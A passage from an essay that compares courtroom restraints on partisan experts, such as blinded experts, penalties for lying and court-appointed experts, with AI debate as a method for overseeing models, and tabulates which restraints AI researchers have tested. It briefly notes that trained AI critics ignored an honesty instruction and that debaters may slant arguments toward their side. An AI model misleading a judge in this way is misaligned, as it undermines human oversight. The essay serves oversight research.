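The American law professor Christopher Robertson proposed "blind" experts. A litigant would ask an intermediary for an opinion, and the intermediary would choose a qualified expert and pay the expert to review the case without revealing which side asked.

Keeping experts from knowing which side hired them should improve accuracy, because the experts whom Murrie and colleagues tested tended to lean towards the side they thought had hired them. Blinding wouldn't remove honest disagreement, though.

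Robertson's own experiment tested whether jurors would find blinded experts more convincing. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, Robertson and Yokum (2012) showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with two medical experts, randomly presenting one or neither as blinded. Jurors found the blinded expert significantly more credible. Presenting the plaintiff's expert as blinded doubled the odds of a verdict for the plaintiff, and presenting the defence's expert as blinded halved them. Damages also shifted by more than $100,000 in the corresponding direction.

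With no blinded expert, 46% of jurors found the doctor negligent. Doubling the odds would raise this to about 63%, and halving them would lower it to about 30%. The researchers had designed the case to include negligent care, so a blinded defence expert presumably led more jurors to the wrong verdict. The experiment shows how much jurors trust blinding but can't show whether that trust is justified, because random assignment meant that the blinded experts had not formed their opinions any differently.

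A litigant could also misuse the procedure by requesting several blinded opinions and presenting only a favourable one. Suppose 30% of qualified experts would honestly support the plaintiff. If her lawyer can consult five of them, there's about an 83% chance that at least one will support her. The jury would then hear from this neutral expert without learning about the others. To prevent this, the intermediary would have to tell the court how many experts it had asked.

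An AI debater has to know which side it is on, but researchers could give the same documents to a separate copy of the model, without telling it which answer either debater was defending or what the user hoped to hear, and show its assessment to the judge. This could reduce the slant that comes from taking a side, but it wouldn't correct a false belief that all the copies learned in training. The judge might also trust the assessment too much because it came from a neutral source.

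### Which restraints have AI researchers tested?

The table covers the AI experiments described here, plus the one with students for penalties.

| Restraint in court | Counterpart in AI debate | What the experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | A filter removes misleading arguments | No test of a filter. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's length after long critiques overwhelmed the judge |
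| Duty to the court | An instruction to be honest | Trained critics behaved much the same with or without it |
| Penalty for lying | A deduction for each false claim that a check finds | Not tested with AI debaters. It helped in Boudreau and McCubbins's experiments with students |
| Commitment before trial | Debaters declare their answers first | Helped the honest side in a game about images of digits |
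| Disclosure of sources | Software verifies quotations | Several experiments used it, but none compared the same debates with and without it |
| Court-appointed expert | A critic that may agree or disagree | Helped in three of five pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* |
| Single joint expert | One neutral adviser replaces the debaters | Not tested |
| Joint questioning | Debaters reply to each other and the judge asks questions | Little or no gain in most tests |
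| Blinding | A model assesses the evidence without knowing either side's position | Not tested |

The most discouraging result concerns the duty to be honest. An English expert has a professional reputation and a conscience to weigh against the client's wishes, but the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained received no reward for following the instruction to be honest.

The weak results for joint questioning come from short debates with AI judges, in which replies added little or nothing. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also reports that letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference in preliminary runs with one of the models. An Australian judge usually begins with a list of the exact points in dispute, which the AI judges didn't have. Requiring such a list before the debate would test the Australian method more fairly.

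Penalties seem especially worth testing because fines for lying helped students in Boudreau and McCubbins's study even on hard problems. Researchers with an answer key could check a small random share of debates, penalize false claims heavily, and measure whether debaters also become more truthful in unchecked debates.
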